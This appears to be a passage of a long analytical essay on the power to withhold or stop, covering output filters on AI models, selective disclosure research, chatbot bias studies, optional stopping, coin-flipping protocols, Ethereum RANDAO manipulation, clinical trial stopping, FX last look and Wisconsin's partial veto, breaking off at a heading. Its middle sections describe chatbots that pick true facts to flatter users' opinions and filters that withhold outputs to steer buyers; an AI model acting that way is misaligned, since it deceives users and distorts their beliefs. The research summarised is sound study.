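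That drop is the basis of what economists call unravelling. When a sender can show all the evidence, readers assume that anything missing is bad news, so a sender with fairly good evidence does better by showing it. Readers then infer something worse from silence, so senders with slightly weaker evidence show theirs too, and in theory only those with the worst evidence have nothing to gain from doing so. Gaps therefore hurt a filter without retries, because an informed reader treats each one as evidence, whereas a filter with retries leaves no gaps to interpret.

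A reader who knows the selection rule can still learn the truth from selected messages. In the example with two facts per round, 64% of the messages support the false claim, but 84% would support it if it were true. By comparing the messages received with these rates, such a reader could become 99% sure that the claim was false after roughly forty messages. It takes about as many to convince an unsuspecting reader that the claim is true.

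Knowing the rule does not always protect the reader, though. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses the evidence. A filter that can only withhold outputs can have a similar effect. Imagine a model that writes accurate product reviews in a market where 20 of 100 products are good. A shopper buys a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. If she sees every review, she buys the 20 good ones.

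The filter's operator now announces that the filter will withhold all the favourable reviews and a quarter of the 80 unfavourable ones. Twenty good products and twenty bad ones then have no review, so a product without a review has a 50% chance of being good, and the shopper buys all forty. The operator has doubled sales purely by withholding reviews, even though the shopper knows the rule and makes no mistake.

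This depends on the operator keeping to the rule. The operator would be tempted to withhold more of the unfavourable reviews, because each additional one withheld would add a sale as long as the shopper trusted the announcement. If she expected the operator to withhold all 80, a missing review would mean only a 20% chance that the product was good, and she would buy nothing.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a similar weakness in an expert's promise. The expert publicly commits to one experiment but may run others and disclose the results selectively. This freedom affects the outcome only if the receiver doesn't know how many extra experiments the expert can run. For a filter, the equivalent would be a secret number of retries. As a real case of withheld evidence, the paper cites Merck's delay in releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart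 problems. The paper adds that falsification is less common than hiding or delaying results and usually carries harsher penalties.

### When selection helps an informed reader

A reader who knows the selection rule may even learn more from a selected report than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random observations with the highest ones from a larger set. The effect of selection depends on how the errors are distributed. Selecting the highest observations helps an informed reader if the errors are normally distributed, hurts if they are exponentially distributed, and makes no difference if they follow a Gumbel distribution.

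Suppose a publisher has ten measurements of the same quantity, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and releases only the highest. That value exceeds the true one by 1.54 on average, which misleads readers who don't know about the selection. Readers who know can subtract 1.54, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, because the highest of ten measurements varies less than a single random one. With exponential errors, which have a longer upper tail, the highest varies more than a single measurement, with a standard deviation of 1.24 instead of 1.

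The two kinds of filter described earlier also differ in how they affect an informed reader. Best-of-*n* delivers the highest-scoring of a fixed number of drafts, whereas a filter that retries until a draft reaches a threshold cuts off everything below it, which statisticians call truncation. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal errors, truncation harms the informed reader, while selecting the highest helps. A score just above a fixed threshold reveals little about the model, since the filter would have kept retrying until it found one. For a given number of drafts, the threshold filter also moves the output further than best-of-*n* does.

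### How well people correct for selection

Few readers know the rule exactly, and even those who do correct for it only partly. Farina and colleagues tested this by letting senders show receivers one or three signals from a pool. The pool contained either exactly that many signals, or 10, or 50, and the receivers knew its size. As the pool grew, senders showed more favourable signals and receivers became more sceptical, as the theory predicts. But the receivers' guesses were still too high in every version.

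Receivers made errors of similar size whether senders left signals out or chose the best from a larger pool. Choosing the best did more damage overall because senders did it far more often. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to show a fixed number of signals would achieve little when the pool is large, since nearly all senders already show as many as they can. A rule requiring a chatbot to always give six reports would have the same weakness if its filter could choose the six from hundreds.

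A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts. When the true value was low, they consistently declined to show high signals that would have misled the receiver. A filter applies its rule every time, so it will hold back such signals only if its operator designs it to.

Another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, raised the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious about the other, so they disclosed more unfavourable information. The receivers did not become more suspicious. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) analyses readers who average what they see without correcting for selection, though it acknowledges that the experimental evidence points to too little scepticism rather than none.

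If people correct for half of the selection, measured in log-odds, the reader of the six reports would end up at about 69%, between the informed reader's 50% and the unsuspecting reader's 84%. Most real readers are probably less able to correct for selection than the participants in these experiments, because they don't know how many drafts or reports a filter discarded.

### What users of chatbots notice

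Chandra and colleagues tested whether suspicion is enough to protect a user who doesn't know how strong the selection is. Their chatbot has no fixed aim. In some rounds it mentions a fact at random, and in others it picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each strength of this bias, and counted how often an ideally rational user became 99% sure of something false.

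False certainty was less common when the chatbot could only choose among true facts than when it could invent them. But users who suspected nothing still became falsely certain significantly more often than with an unbiased chatbot, even when the chatbot was selective in only 10% of rounds. Users who knew the chatbot might be biased, and estimated the bias as they went along, did much better, but they were still significantly worse off than with an unbiased chatbot once the chatbot was selective in 20% of rounds or more.

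The chatbot that told only the truth misled these wary users more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves fainter statistical traces. When a chatbot invented facts in most rounds, its messages agreed with the user so reliably that wary users noticed the pattern and discounted them.

Real people are less consistent than these simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users became more sceptical when they noticed that a chatbot was flattering them, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it. Two men whose delusions were reported in the press both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on anyway.

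A small experiment with slanted chatbots suggests that people look harder for bias when a chatbot disagrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust score of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their views and 4.56 to one that opposed them. The first two scores were each significantly higher than the third. The slant came from the chatbots' design rather than from a filter, but an operator could presumably hide filtering more easily from readers who already agreed with the outputs it let through.

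Outright refusals are more visible, but a single user may learn little from them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. To find a pattern, they wrote 216 political requests in sets of three. The requests in each set differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so that one concerned China, one a foreign democracy and one an invented place.

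Chinese-developed models refused requests about China substantially more often than otherwise identical requests about other countries. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. A user who asked only about Beijing would see a refusal but could not know that the model would have helped with the same request about Washington.

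Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the models' training or from separate filters, and they don't claim that national regulation caused them. A broader comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap in refusals was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it vanished when they left out two of the American models.

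The form of a refusal also affects what a user can infer. Liu and colleagues found that when users wrote in Chinese, the models shifted from refusing openly towards deflecting, or responding with something other than what the user asked for. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) divides refusals to discuss political figures into error messages, canned replies and refusals written by the model. A canned reply is easy to recognise, but when a model writes that it doesn't know a politician, the user can't tell whether it is censoring the subject or really doesn't know. If readers don't notice that something is missing, they have no reason to assume the worst about it, so unravelling doesn't start.

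### Training a model on what the filter passed

In the cases so far, the filter leaves the model unchanged, so the operator has to keep discarding drafts. If developers train the next version of the model on the delivered answers, it will tend to produce the kind of answers the filter lets through. This is already common in a mild form. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-*n* outputs to train its Llama 2 models, and that several research groups have since developed ways to train a model to imitate its own best-of-*n* answers.

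Consider a filter that passes every answer recommending the hotel and half of the others. Out of 100 answers, 2 recommend the hotel and 98 don't, so 2 and 49 get through. A new model that reproduces this mix exactly recommends the hotel in 3.9% of its answers. Each further round doubles the odds again:

| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Share of answers that recommend the hotel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
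| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 9 | 91% |

If the filter passes a share *a* of the wanted answers and *b* of the others, each round multiplies the odds of a wanted answer by *a*/*b*. With starting odds of 2/98 and *a*/*b* = 2, the odds after *r* rounds are (2/98) × 2<sup>*r*</sup>.

Without retraining the model, a filter could pass only one in 64 of the other answers if it were to reach 57%, and the model would have to write 28 drafts per delivered answer for as long as the operator wanted the effect. With retraining, the filter never discards more than about half of the drafts, and the operator can switch it off after six rounds. The new model's answers then have no gaps for a user to find.

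A stricter filter works faster. If developers train a model to imitate the best of every 16 answers it gives, and answers naming the hotel score highest, their share rises from 2% to 28% after one round and to 99% after two.

Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied this kind of loop, in which people select some of a model's outputs and developers train the next model on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the selection implicitly optimises a fixed preference. The 2026 paper lists bias amplification as the risk and describes adding real data to the training set as stabilising.

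*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the effect in experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Over repeated rounds of selection and retraining, the model produced more and more pictures of airplanes, the class the selection favoured most.

The stabilising effect of real data depends on how much of it there is. In the hotel example, if half of the training data in each round consists of original answers, 2% of which recommend the hotel, the hotel's share levels off at about 10.5%. If only a tenth of the training data is original, the share climbs to about 80%. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 experiments with deliberately manipulated selection, adding real data pulled the model's output back towards the real mix, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the manipulation.

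The exact doubling in the example assumes that each new model copies its training data perfectly. Real training is less precise, and a model may also pick up other features of the answers that got through, such as their length or tone. The filter's mistakes also end up in the training data. If the filter passes 95% of the answers that recommend the hotel and wrongly passes 5% of the rest, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a recommendation by 19, so the share of answers recommending the hotel rises from 2% to 28% and then to 88%. Errors that would ruin the filter's results in a single pass therefore only delay those results when the model is retrained on what got through.

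People's preferences may also change as they use the model. The 2026 paper on co-evolving preferences analyses a loop in which users' tastes and the model's outputs influence each other, and warns that preferences may drift and outputs may become less varied. It also proposes steering where the loop settles by choosing which reference data to mix into the training set and in what proportion. This goes beyond stop authority because it involves adding material instead of withholding it.

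## How much power lies in choosing the moment to stop?

A filter that discards drafts depends on the model to write new ones. But many processes run only once, and the person who can stop them chooses only when to do so. A gambler can leave the table, an investor can sell, and a researcher can end a trial. How much they gain from this choice depends mainly on whether the process tends in one direction and whether they can see a result before deciding.

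### A fair game that one player can end

Suppose a player wins a point whenever a fair coin lands heads, loses a point whenever it lands tails, and may leave after any toss. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale: whatever has happened so far, the expected next score equals the present one. If *X*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and *T* is the moment at which the player leaves, then according to the optional stopping theorem

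E[*X*<sub>*T*</sub>] = *X*<sub>0</sub>

No rule for when to leave changes the player's average result, because each further toss adds zero on average.

The theorem requires that the player decide from past tosses, without seeing the next one, and that the game have some limit, such as a deadline. A player with endless time and credit could wait for a score of +1, which is certain to come eventually. But the average wait is infinite, and the player may run up any amount of debt on the way. With a deadline of 100 tosses, 92% of players who wait for +1 reach it. The other 8% are down by an average of 11.6 points when time runs out, which exactly cancels the winners' gains.

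The choice of when to stop does change the odds of winning. Suppose the player leaves on reaching +1 or −9, and let *p* be the probability of ending at +1. The average must be zero, so *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 0 and *p* = 0.9. In general, a player who stops at +*a* or −*b* ends at +*a* with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), after *ab* tosses on average. Moving the lower limit from −9 to −99 raises the chance of a win from 90% to 99% and the average length of the game from 9 tosses to 99.

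### Any distribution with the same average

Stopping at one of two fixed limits gives only two possible results, but a player who sets new limits along the way can obtain many more. Suppose the player wants to finish at −3, −1, +1 or +3 with equal probability. The player first waits for +2 or −2. From +2 the player waits for +1 or +3, and from −2 for −3 or −1. Each result then has a probability of one quarter.

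In 1961 Skorokhod proved how much control a stopping rule can have over the result of Brownian motion, a continuous random path with no tendency up or down, like that of a microscopic particle hit by molecules. *The Skorokhod embedding problem and its offspring* states that for any distribution with a finite variance and a mean equal to the path's starting point, there is a stopping rule with a finite average wait that produces exactly that distribution of results.

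Skorokhod's own rule required randomness from outside the path. In effect, the stopper picks a pair of limits at random and stops when the path reaches one of them. Later mathematicians found other rules, including one that makes the highest point before the stop as high as possible, which would suit someone whose pay depended on the peak.

A more extreme distribution takes longer to produce. If the path's variance grows by one per second, the average wait in seconds equals the variance of the chosen distribution. The four-way result above takes 5 seconds on average, while a 99.9% chance of +1 against a 0.1% chance of −999 takes 999 seconds.

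Someone who can only stop a fair process can therefore choose everything about the distribution of results except its average. A commander who could move the path directly could choose the average too. The stopper may still reach a different average, as the player who waits for +1 without a deadline does, but the average wait is then infinite. *Skorokhod embeddings, minimality and non-centred target distributions* studies minimal stopping rules for targets of this kind, meaning rules for which no earlier stop would give the same distribution.

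Even if stopping leaves the average unchanged, it can hurt the person who pays for the rare losses when someone else collects the frequent gains. Imagine ten traders who each bet the firm's money on a fair game and stop at a profit of $1 million or a loss of $9 million. On average, nine succeed and one fails, so the firm's trading profit is zero. If each successful trader receives a tenth of the profit as a bonus and the unsuccessful one pays nothing back, the firm loses $900,000 in all. The firm also sees good records from nine traders in ten, and would see them from ninety-nine in a hundred if the loss limit were $99 million.

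Conversely, someone who needs to gain nine points and has only one to lose can stop at +9 or −1. This strategy succeeds one time in ten.

### When the process has a trend

Few processes outside a casino are perfectly fair, and casino games aren't either. Under mild conditions, a random process can be split into a fair game and a trend, where the trend for each step is known just before the step happens. If *A*<sub>*T*</sub> is the trend accumulated by the time of the stop, then under the same kind of limits as before

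E[*X*<sub>*T*</sub>] = *X*<sub>0</sub> + E[*A*<sub>*T*</sub>]

With a biased coin, the timing of the stop can change the player's average result, because it determines how many tosses the bias affects. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the player gains an average of 0.2 points per toss. A player who stops at +1 or −9 ends at +1 in 99% of games and gains 0.91 points per game on average. If the coin lands heads only 40% of the time, the same player ends at +1 in 66% of games and loses 2.4 points per game on average, so it's better not to play.

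Being able to pause helps more. If the tosses alternate between the good coin and the bad one, a player who sits out the bad coin's tosses gains 0.2 points per toss played. The drones that hovered through some legs of a shared flight path used a trend in the same way, since the direction of each leg was known in advance.

The stopper can raise the average even when the trend is unknown, because early results carry information about later ones. Suppose the player has either the good coin or the bad one, with equal probability. The first toss is worth nothing on average. If it lands heads, the chance that the coin is the good one rises to 60%, and the next toss is worth 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.04 points. If it lands tails, the player leaves. Someone deciding which of several projects or agents to halt is probably in a similar position most of the time, learning about the trend from early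 results.

### Quitting after seeing the result

The theorem also fails if the stopper can look ahead. Say that one party sees a coin toss first and can refuse it, and that a refusal brings one new toss, which is final. The first toss shows the wanted side half the time. In the other half, the new toss shows it half the time, so the wanted side comes up three times in four. With *m* refusals available, and a base rate of *p* for the wanted result, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*+1</sup>. (Currency dealers who reject a trade after watching the price move have a similar advantage.)

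The problem is hard to avoid when two people toss a coin at a distance. Alice might choose heads or tails and lock her choice in a digital envelope that she can't alter and Bob can't open. Bob then announces his own choice, and Alice opens the envelope. If the choices match, the result is heads, and otherwise tails. Alice knows the result as soon as Bob announces his choice, so if she dislikes it, she can claim that her connection failed instead of opening the envelope.

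How much Alice gains by stopping depends on what Bob does next. If he tosses a coin of his own, she gets the side she wants three times in four. If he knows which side she wants, he can count a refusal as a loss for her, but then an honest Alice with a bad connection loses too. He could also declare that there is no result. *Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) notes that protocols that allow this, called secure "with abort", can have almost no bias, given a standard cryptographic assumption. The stricter definition doesn't allow it. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) explains that the honest parties must always produce a common result, even if they have caught somebody cheating.

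Under that definition, more rounds of messages can shrink the advantage but not remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* (Cleve, 1986) proved that in any efficient two-party protocol with *r* rounds, one party can bias the other's result by an amount of order 1/*r*. Roughly, this is because each party needs a fallback result at every point in case the other quits. The two fallbacks agree only half the time before the first message and must always agree after the last, so some message has to raise their agreement by an amount of order 1/*r*. At that point, one party knows more about the result than the other's fallback reflects, and can use that knowledge to decide whether to quit.

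A simple protocol does much worse than this bound. The parties toss *r* coins one after another and take the majority, and if one quits, the other tosses the remaining coins alone. With 101 coins, the first hundred are tied 8% of the time. A party who waits for such a tie, sees the last coin first and quits if it goes against them gains a quarter of that, or 2 percentage points. With 10,001 coins, the same party gains 0.2 points. A hundred times as many rounds cut the advantage only tenfold because the bias is of order 1/√*r*.

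*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) closed the gap with a protocol whose bias is of order 1/*r*. The real result first appears in a secret, randomly chosen round, and before that the parties see only random bits unrelated to it. A party who wants to quit just as the result appears therefore has to guess the round.

The improvement needs stronger cryptography. Cleve and Impagliazzo studied parties with unlimited computing power who follow every instruction but may quit early, so quitting is their only way to bias the result. Such a party can always obtain a bias of order 1/√*r*, according to *Fair Coin Flipping*. The guaranteed bias was at first only 1/(2560√*r*), or 0.004 percentage points for a hundred rounds, according to *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (2019), which improves the constant about a hundredfold and extends the result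 to coins with any starting odds. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) treats it as an open question how much public-key cryptography a protocol needs to do better than 1/√*r*.

Cleve's bound also applies to larger groups unless a majority is honest. An honest majority can together hold enough information to finish the toss without those who quit.

### Ethereum's random beacon

The blockchain Ethereum runs a coin toss of this kind every few minutes, with money at stake. It divides time into 12-second slots and groups every 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, one validator, a participant who has deposited currency as security, may add a block of transactions and earn a reward. A regularly updated random number called RANDAO determines which validators get the slots.

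Each block changes the RANDAO value. The block's proposer signs the current epoch number, and the software mixes a hash of the signature into RANDAO. Because a validator has only one valid signature for each epoch, it can choose only whether to publish its block or withhold it, and withholding leaves RANDAO unchanged. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next.

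A validator in the middle of the epoch gains nothing by withholding, since later contributions will scramble the number anyway. But someone who controls the last *k* slots can calculate the result of every combination of publishing and withholding, and so has 2<sup>*k*</sup> results to choose from. If a wanted event has a base rate of 10%, controlling the last three slots gives eight independent chances at it, and

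1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 57%

The figure is 19% with one slot and 97% with five. The stopper sometimes gives up blocks to do this. With three slots, a stopper who always picks the successful combination with the fewest missed blocks, and publishes everything if none succeeds, misses 0.74 blocks on average.

In July 2023, Wahrstätter's *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* replayed a real case in which validators belonging to Lido, a staking pool, held the last eight slots of an epoch and published all eight blocks. They received 7 slots two epochs later. Wahrstätter computed all 256 alternatives and found that missing four particular blocks would have given them 16 slots, a net gain of five after subtracting the four missed blocks. Lido consists of some thirty independent operators, so no single party had this choice. Coinbase, which ran 7 to 8% of validators itself, could have gained only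 about 7 slots in a week in which it could expect around 3,500. That estimated gain excludes epochs in which it held just the last slot.

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, computed the most that any manipulator could gain in the long run. The best strategy weighs the blocks missed now against the slots won in the coming epoch, and takes into account how many of those are final slots, which allow more manipulation later. For someone with 20% of the stake, holding the last slot is worth 0.9 blocks beyond the slot itself, holding the last three is worth 2.3, and holding the last eight is worth 4.55. Going from three slots to eight multiplies the number of possible results by 32 but less than doubles the gain.

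Long runs of final slots are also rare. A validator with 10% of the stake controls the last three slots in one epoch out of a thousand, or about once every four and a half days. The best strategy raises that validator's overall share of slots from 10% to 10.19%. With 20% of the stake the share rises to 20.68%, and with 45% to 48.49%.

But blocks can differ in value. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) recalculates the gains for several reward schemes. In one, 40% of the reward from a missed block passes to the next block, so a manipulator who also holds the next slot recovers part of the loss. In another, anyone who proposes five or more blocks in a row earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, much as a trader might profit from controlling a price for a full minute. The table gives the manipulator's extra income compared with publishing every block.

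| Share of stake | Every block worth the same | 40% of a missed reward passes on | Bonus for five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 5.1–5.2% | 10.3–10.6% |

The bonus scheme is a stylised example, and Alpturer and colleagues note that Ethereum currently offers little systematic profit from consecutive blocks.

The gains look very different for someone who wants one particular slot, perhaps because a valuable sale will happen then. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) analysed attacks that hold favourable slots from one epoch to the next until the wanted slot comes within reach. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a forum post about the paper, a pool with 28% of the stake could win any chosen slot with 65% probability, and a coalition with 33% could do so with 99.5% probability. The 28% pool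 would choose among 24 results on average and sacrifice only 1.1 slots.

A manipulator can thus have a large influence over one event and hardly any over its own average share, much as the player of the fair game could shift the odds without shifting the mean. But besides withholding the manipulator's own blocks, these attacks push other validators' blocks out of the chain, on average half an honest block per attack, which amounts to stopping other people's contributions as well.

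There is little sign that anyone has tried this. Alpturer and Weinberg examined about 125,000 epochs and found no significant rise in missed blocks at the end of an epoch. This is good evidence against constant manipulation but only weak evidence against occasional attacks. At the average miss rate of 0.95%, each position in the epoch would have about 1,190 missed blocks across the sample, with a standard deviation of 34, so around two dozen deliberate misses would not stand out.

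Someone with no stake could buy influence over the result from a validator who is able to withhold blocks. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a contract, PayToBias, that auctions the choice of which blocks to withhold. The validator reveals its *k* contributions, outsiders bid on the combinations they prefer, and the validator has an incentive to carry out the combination with the highest total bid.

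Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Longer epochs reduce the manipulator's percentage gain under all the reward schemes that Alpturer and colleagues tested.
- Penalties can make withholding unprofitable. In their scheme, missing the last slot costs eight times as much as missing the slot seven places earlier, and further misses raise the penalty. For stakes of 5 to 10%, they calculated how large the penalty must be before publishing every block is close to the best strategy. Honest validators with a bad connection would pay it too, though less than under a flat penalty of the same size, because most accidental misses happen earlier in the epoch.
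- Secret sharing lets other participants supply a missing contribution. Do, Tran and Le (2024), in *RANDAO-based RNG*, propose such a scheme and conclude that it can prevent last-minute withholding under favourable network conditions.
- A verifiable delay function takes a fixed time to compute, however fast the computer. If the final number came from one, a validator would have to publish or withhold before it could know the result. Wahrstätter favoured this solution but reported no concrete plans to adopt it.

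### Trials that stop when the data look good

Researchers running an experiment can also see results before deciding whether to stop. In medicine, a common standard counts a result as statistically significant if a difference at least as large would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time. That calculation assumes that the researchers test the data once, at a point fixed in advance. If they test repeatedly and stop as soon as the result is significant, they will find a significant difference by chance more than 5% of the time.

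Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how repeated looks at the data raise the false-positive rate in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. If a treatment does nothing and the looks are equally spaced, two looks raise the rate from 5% to about 8%, five looks to 14% and ten looks to 19%. Ten separate experiments would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The rate for ten looks is lower because successive looks share most of their data, so their results tend to agree. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

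These results are consistent with the optional stopping theorem. If the treatment does nothing, the running total of differences between patients is a fair game, and choosing when to stop cannot change its average. But the researchers report how often the total crosses a threshold, which choosing when to stop can change.

Selective stopping can also distort the reported average effect. Suppose each patient in a trial does one point better or worse than expected, with equal probability. The researcher stops after the first patient if the result is good and otherwise treats one more. Half of such trials report an average of +1, a quarter report 0 and a quarter report −1, so the mean of the reports is +0.25. The total scores still average zero, since half are +1, a quarter are 0 and a quarter are −2. The good results come from shorter trials than the bad ones, so a reader who weights every trial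 equally will overrate the treatment.

Researchers can't simply promise not to look, because a trial may have to end early if a treatment is harming patients or clearly saving lives. Group-sequential designs let them look at planned points and compensate with stricter thresholds. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, used the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, made early stopping very hard and left the final test almost unchanged. Both designs hold the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five looks, the results must be at least this unlikely to have arisen by chance:

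| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The stricter thresholds make it harder to detect a treatment that works, so the researchers must plan for more patients in case the trial runs to its end. With five looks and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the maximum number of patients is about 21% higher than in a trial with a single test under Pocock's design, and about 3% higher under O'Brien and Fleming's. But a trial of an effective treatment will often stop well before reaching that maximum.

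The thresholds control how often a useless treatment passes the test, but the estimated effect in trials that stop early still tends to be too large. Pooling all the trials and weighting each by its number of patients removes the distortion in the two-patient example, if the researchers also publish the trials that ended badly.

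## What has happened where people held only a power to stop?

Currency dealers can often see how things are going before deciding whether to stop, which trial designers try to prevent in their trials. When a client asks to trade at a price the bank has shown, the bank holds the request, usually for some milliseconds, before accepting or rejecting it. Traders call this last look. The bank cannot make the client trade, but it can refuse any single order after seeing how the market has moved.

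Dealers reasonably argue that they need last look because they show the same price on many platforms at once, and a faster trader could otherwise buy at an outdated price on all of them. But the delay can also let a dealer refuse only the trades that have become unprofitable for it. Suppose a client asks to buy a million euros at $1.1000, and during the delay the market price is equally likely to rise or fall by a hundredth of a cent. If it rises, the dealer refuses and the client pays $100 more elsewhere. If it falls, the dealer accepts. A binding quote would have required the dealer to accept in both cases, so last look costs the client $50 per request on average. A dealer who refused after moves in either direction would gain nothing, because the refusals would save clients money as often as they cost them money.

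In November 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look. The bank's system had rejected orders that became unprofitable for the bank when prices moved during the delay. When clients asked why their orders had been rejected, staff blamed technical problems or gave vague answers. Barclays also agreed to pay $50 million to settle a lawsuit by clients. In 2017 the same regulator fined Credit Suisse $135 million for several kinds of misconduct in currency trading, including its use of last look.

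The industry's own limits are in Principle 17 of the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *FX Global Code*, which central banks and market participants from 20 jurisdictions developed together. Under the principle, dealers should use the delay only to check that a request is valid and that the price still holds. They should also tell clients how long the check usually takes and how price moves in either direction affect the decision. A client's request gives the dealer valuable information, which the dealer could trade on before refusing the request. Golovtchenko (2017), in *GFXC Revises Last Look Section of the FX Global Code of Conduct*, reported that the committee revised the principle in December 2017 to say that dealers should not do this. According to LeapRate, the revision treats some arrangements differently, including "cover and deal", in which the dealer covers the client's order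 in the market before filling it.

The Code is voluntary, and a dealer who openly rejects only the trades that would lose money can still comply with its disclosure rule. The committee's *GFXC updates FX Global Code and enhances Disclosure Cover Sheets* (2025) announced better standard disclosure forms for dealers and platforms, along with a new version of the Code. These forms help clients who compare dealers and can move their business, but dealers can still choose which trades to reject.

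### A governor who can delete digits

Since 1930, Wisconsin's governors have been able to veto parts of a spending bill and sign the rest. According to Newsday, this partial veto is the broadest of any state, and governors of both parties have used it to reshape spending bills. The governor acts after both houses have agreed on a text and can't add anything to it. But if a bill says that a board "may not raise the fee", striking "not" gives the board a power that the legislature meant to deny it.

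Wisconsin governors used to strike single letters to make new words, a practice called the "Vanna White veto" after the game show presenter who turned over letters. Voters banned it in 1990, but governors could still join pieces of separate sentences, which was called the "Frankenstein veto". In the 2005 budget, Governor Jim Doyle cut a 752-word passage to 20 words, which moved $427 million out of the state's transportation fund. Ballotpedia quotes the state's Legislative Reference Bureau as saying that legislators proposed a ban largely because of Doyle's vetoes that year, and that both parties supported it. Voters approved the ban in 2008.

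Neither ban mentioned digits. The 2023 budget increased the amount school districts could raise by $325 per pupil in each of "the 2023-24 school year and the 2024-25 school year". Governor Tony Evers struck the words between the dates, along with some digits and a hyphen, which made the period 2023–2425. Districts now had 402 annual increases instead of two, for a total of $130,650 per pupil rather than $650, unless a later law changes this.

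The result depended on the ability to strike individual digits. Counting the preceding "for the", the phrase contains eight words and two dates. A governor who could strike only whole words and dates would have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to cut it. If the governor could also strike each digit and hyphen, there would be 2<sup>22</sup>, or about 4.2 million. Nearly all of these leave nonsense, but one leaves the year 2425.

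The legislature could have overridden the veto. The Senate voted to do so, but the Assembly declined to vote (Wisconsin Legislature, 2025). Opponents then went to the state's Supreme Court, which upheld the veto by four votes to three in *LeMieux v. Evers*, with Karofsky (2025) writing the main opinion. The State Democracy Research Initiative (2025) explains that the majority read the 1990 ban literally, as covering letters but not digits, which the court had treated separately both before and after voters adopted the ban.

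Wisconsin Public Radio reports that justices had previously called the veto "extreme" and "outrageous". The majority still held that the constitution sets no limit based on how much a partial veto changes policy. Under the court's older tests, as the State Democracy Research Initiative describes them, the text left after a veto must be a "complete, entire, and workable" law and "germane" to the original bill. The second test prevents a governor from turning a school budget into a hunting law, but it allowed a governor to make a two-year measure last four centuries because the subject was still school funding. In 2020 the court struck down three of Evers's vetoes, but no majority agreed on a stricter test.

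Legislators responded with a third constitutional amendment, which bars governors from using the partial veto to create or increase any tax or fee, or to authorise anyone else to do so. Wisconsin's legislature can send an amendment to voters without the governor's consent, but must first pass it in two consecutive two-year sessions. FOX6's *Did Wisconsin Constitutional Amendment referendums pass?* gives the wording and reports that voters approved the amendment in November 2026. Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional referendums* puts the vote in favour at 50.7%.

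Supporters of the referendum argued that one person with a pen should not set tax policy. Critics replied that a strong veto was useful, and WUWM's *Wisconsin partial veto referendum passes* (2026) reports their view that Evers had used it to make a powerful statement about resources for public education. Wisconsin Public Radio's *‘400-Year Veto’ Fight Heads To Wisconsin Voters In November* (2026) reports that Democratic legislators had also defended the veto, saying Evers had no other choice because Republicans would not fund schools adequately.

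Unlike the first two amendments, the new one bans a result, whatever the governor strikes to get it. That makes it harder to evade with a new technique, but it covers only taxes and fees. A governor could presumably still strike digits to extend a grant or a deadline. The amendment also took a long time, with more than three years between the veto and the vote. Legislators could limit Evers's veto this way because he had no power to stop a constitutional amendment. WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means* (2026) describes such amendments as a way for the legislature to get around the governor's veto more generally, and voters approved nine of twelve during his eight years in office.

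### A prosecutor who could strike jurors

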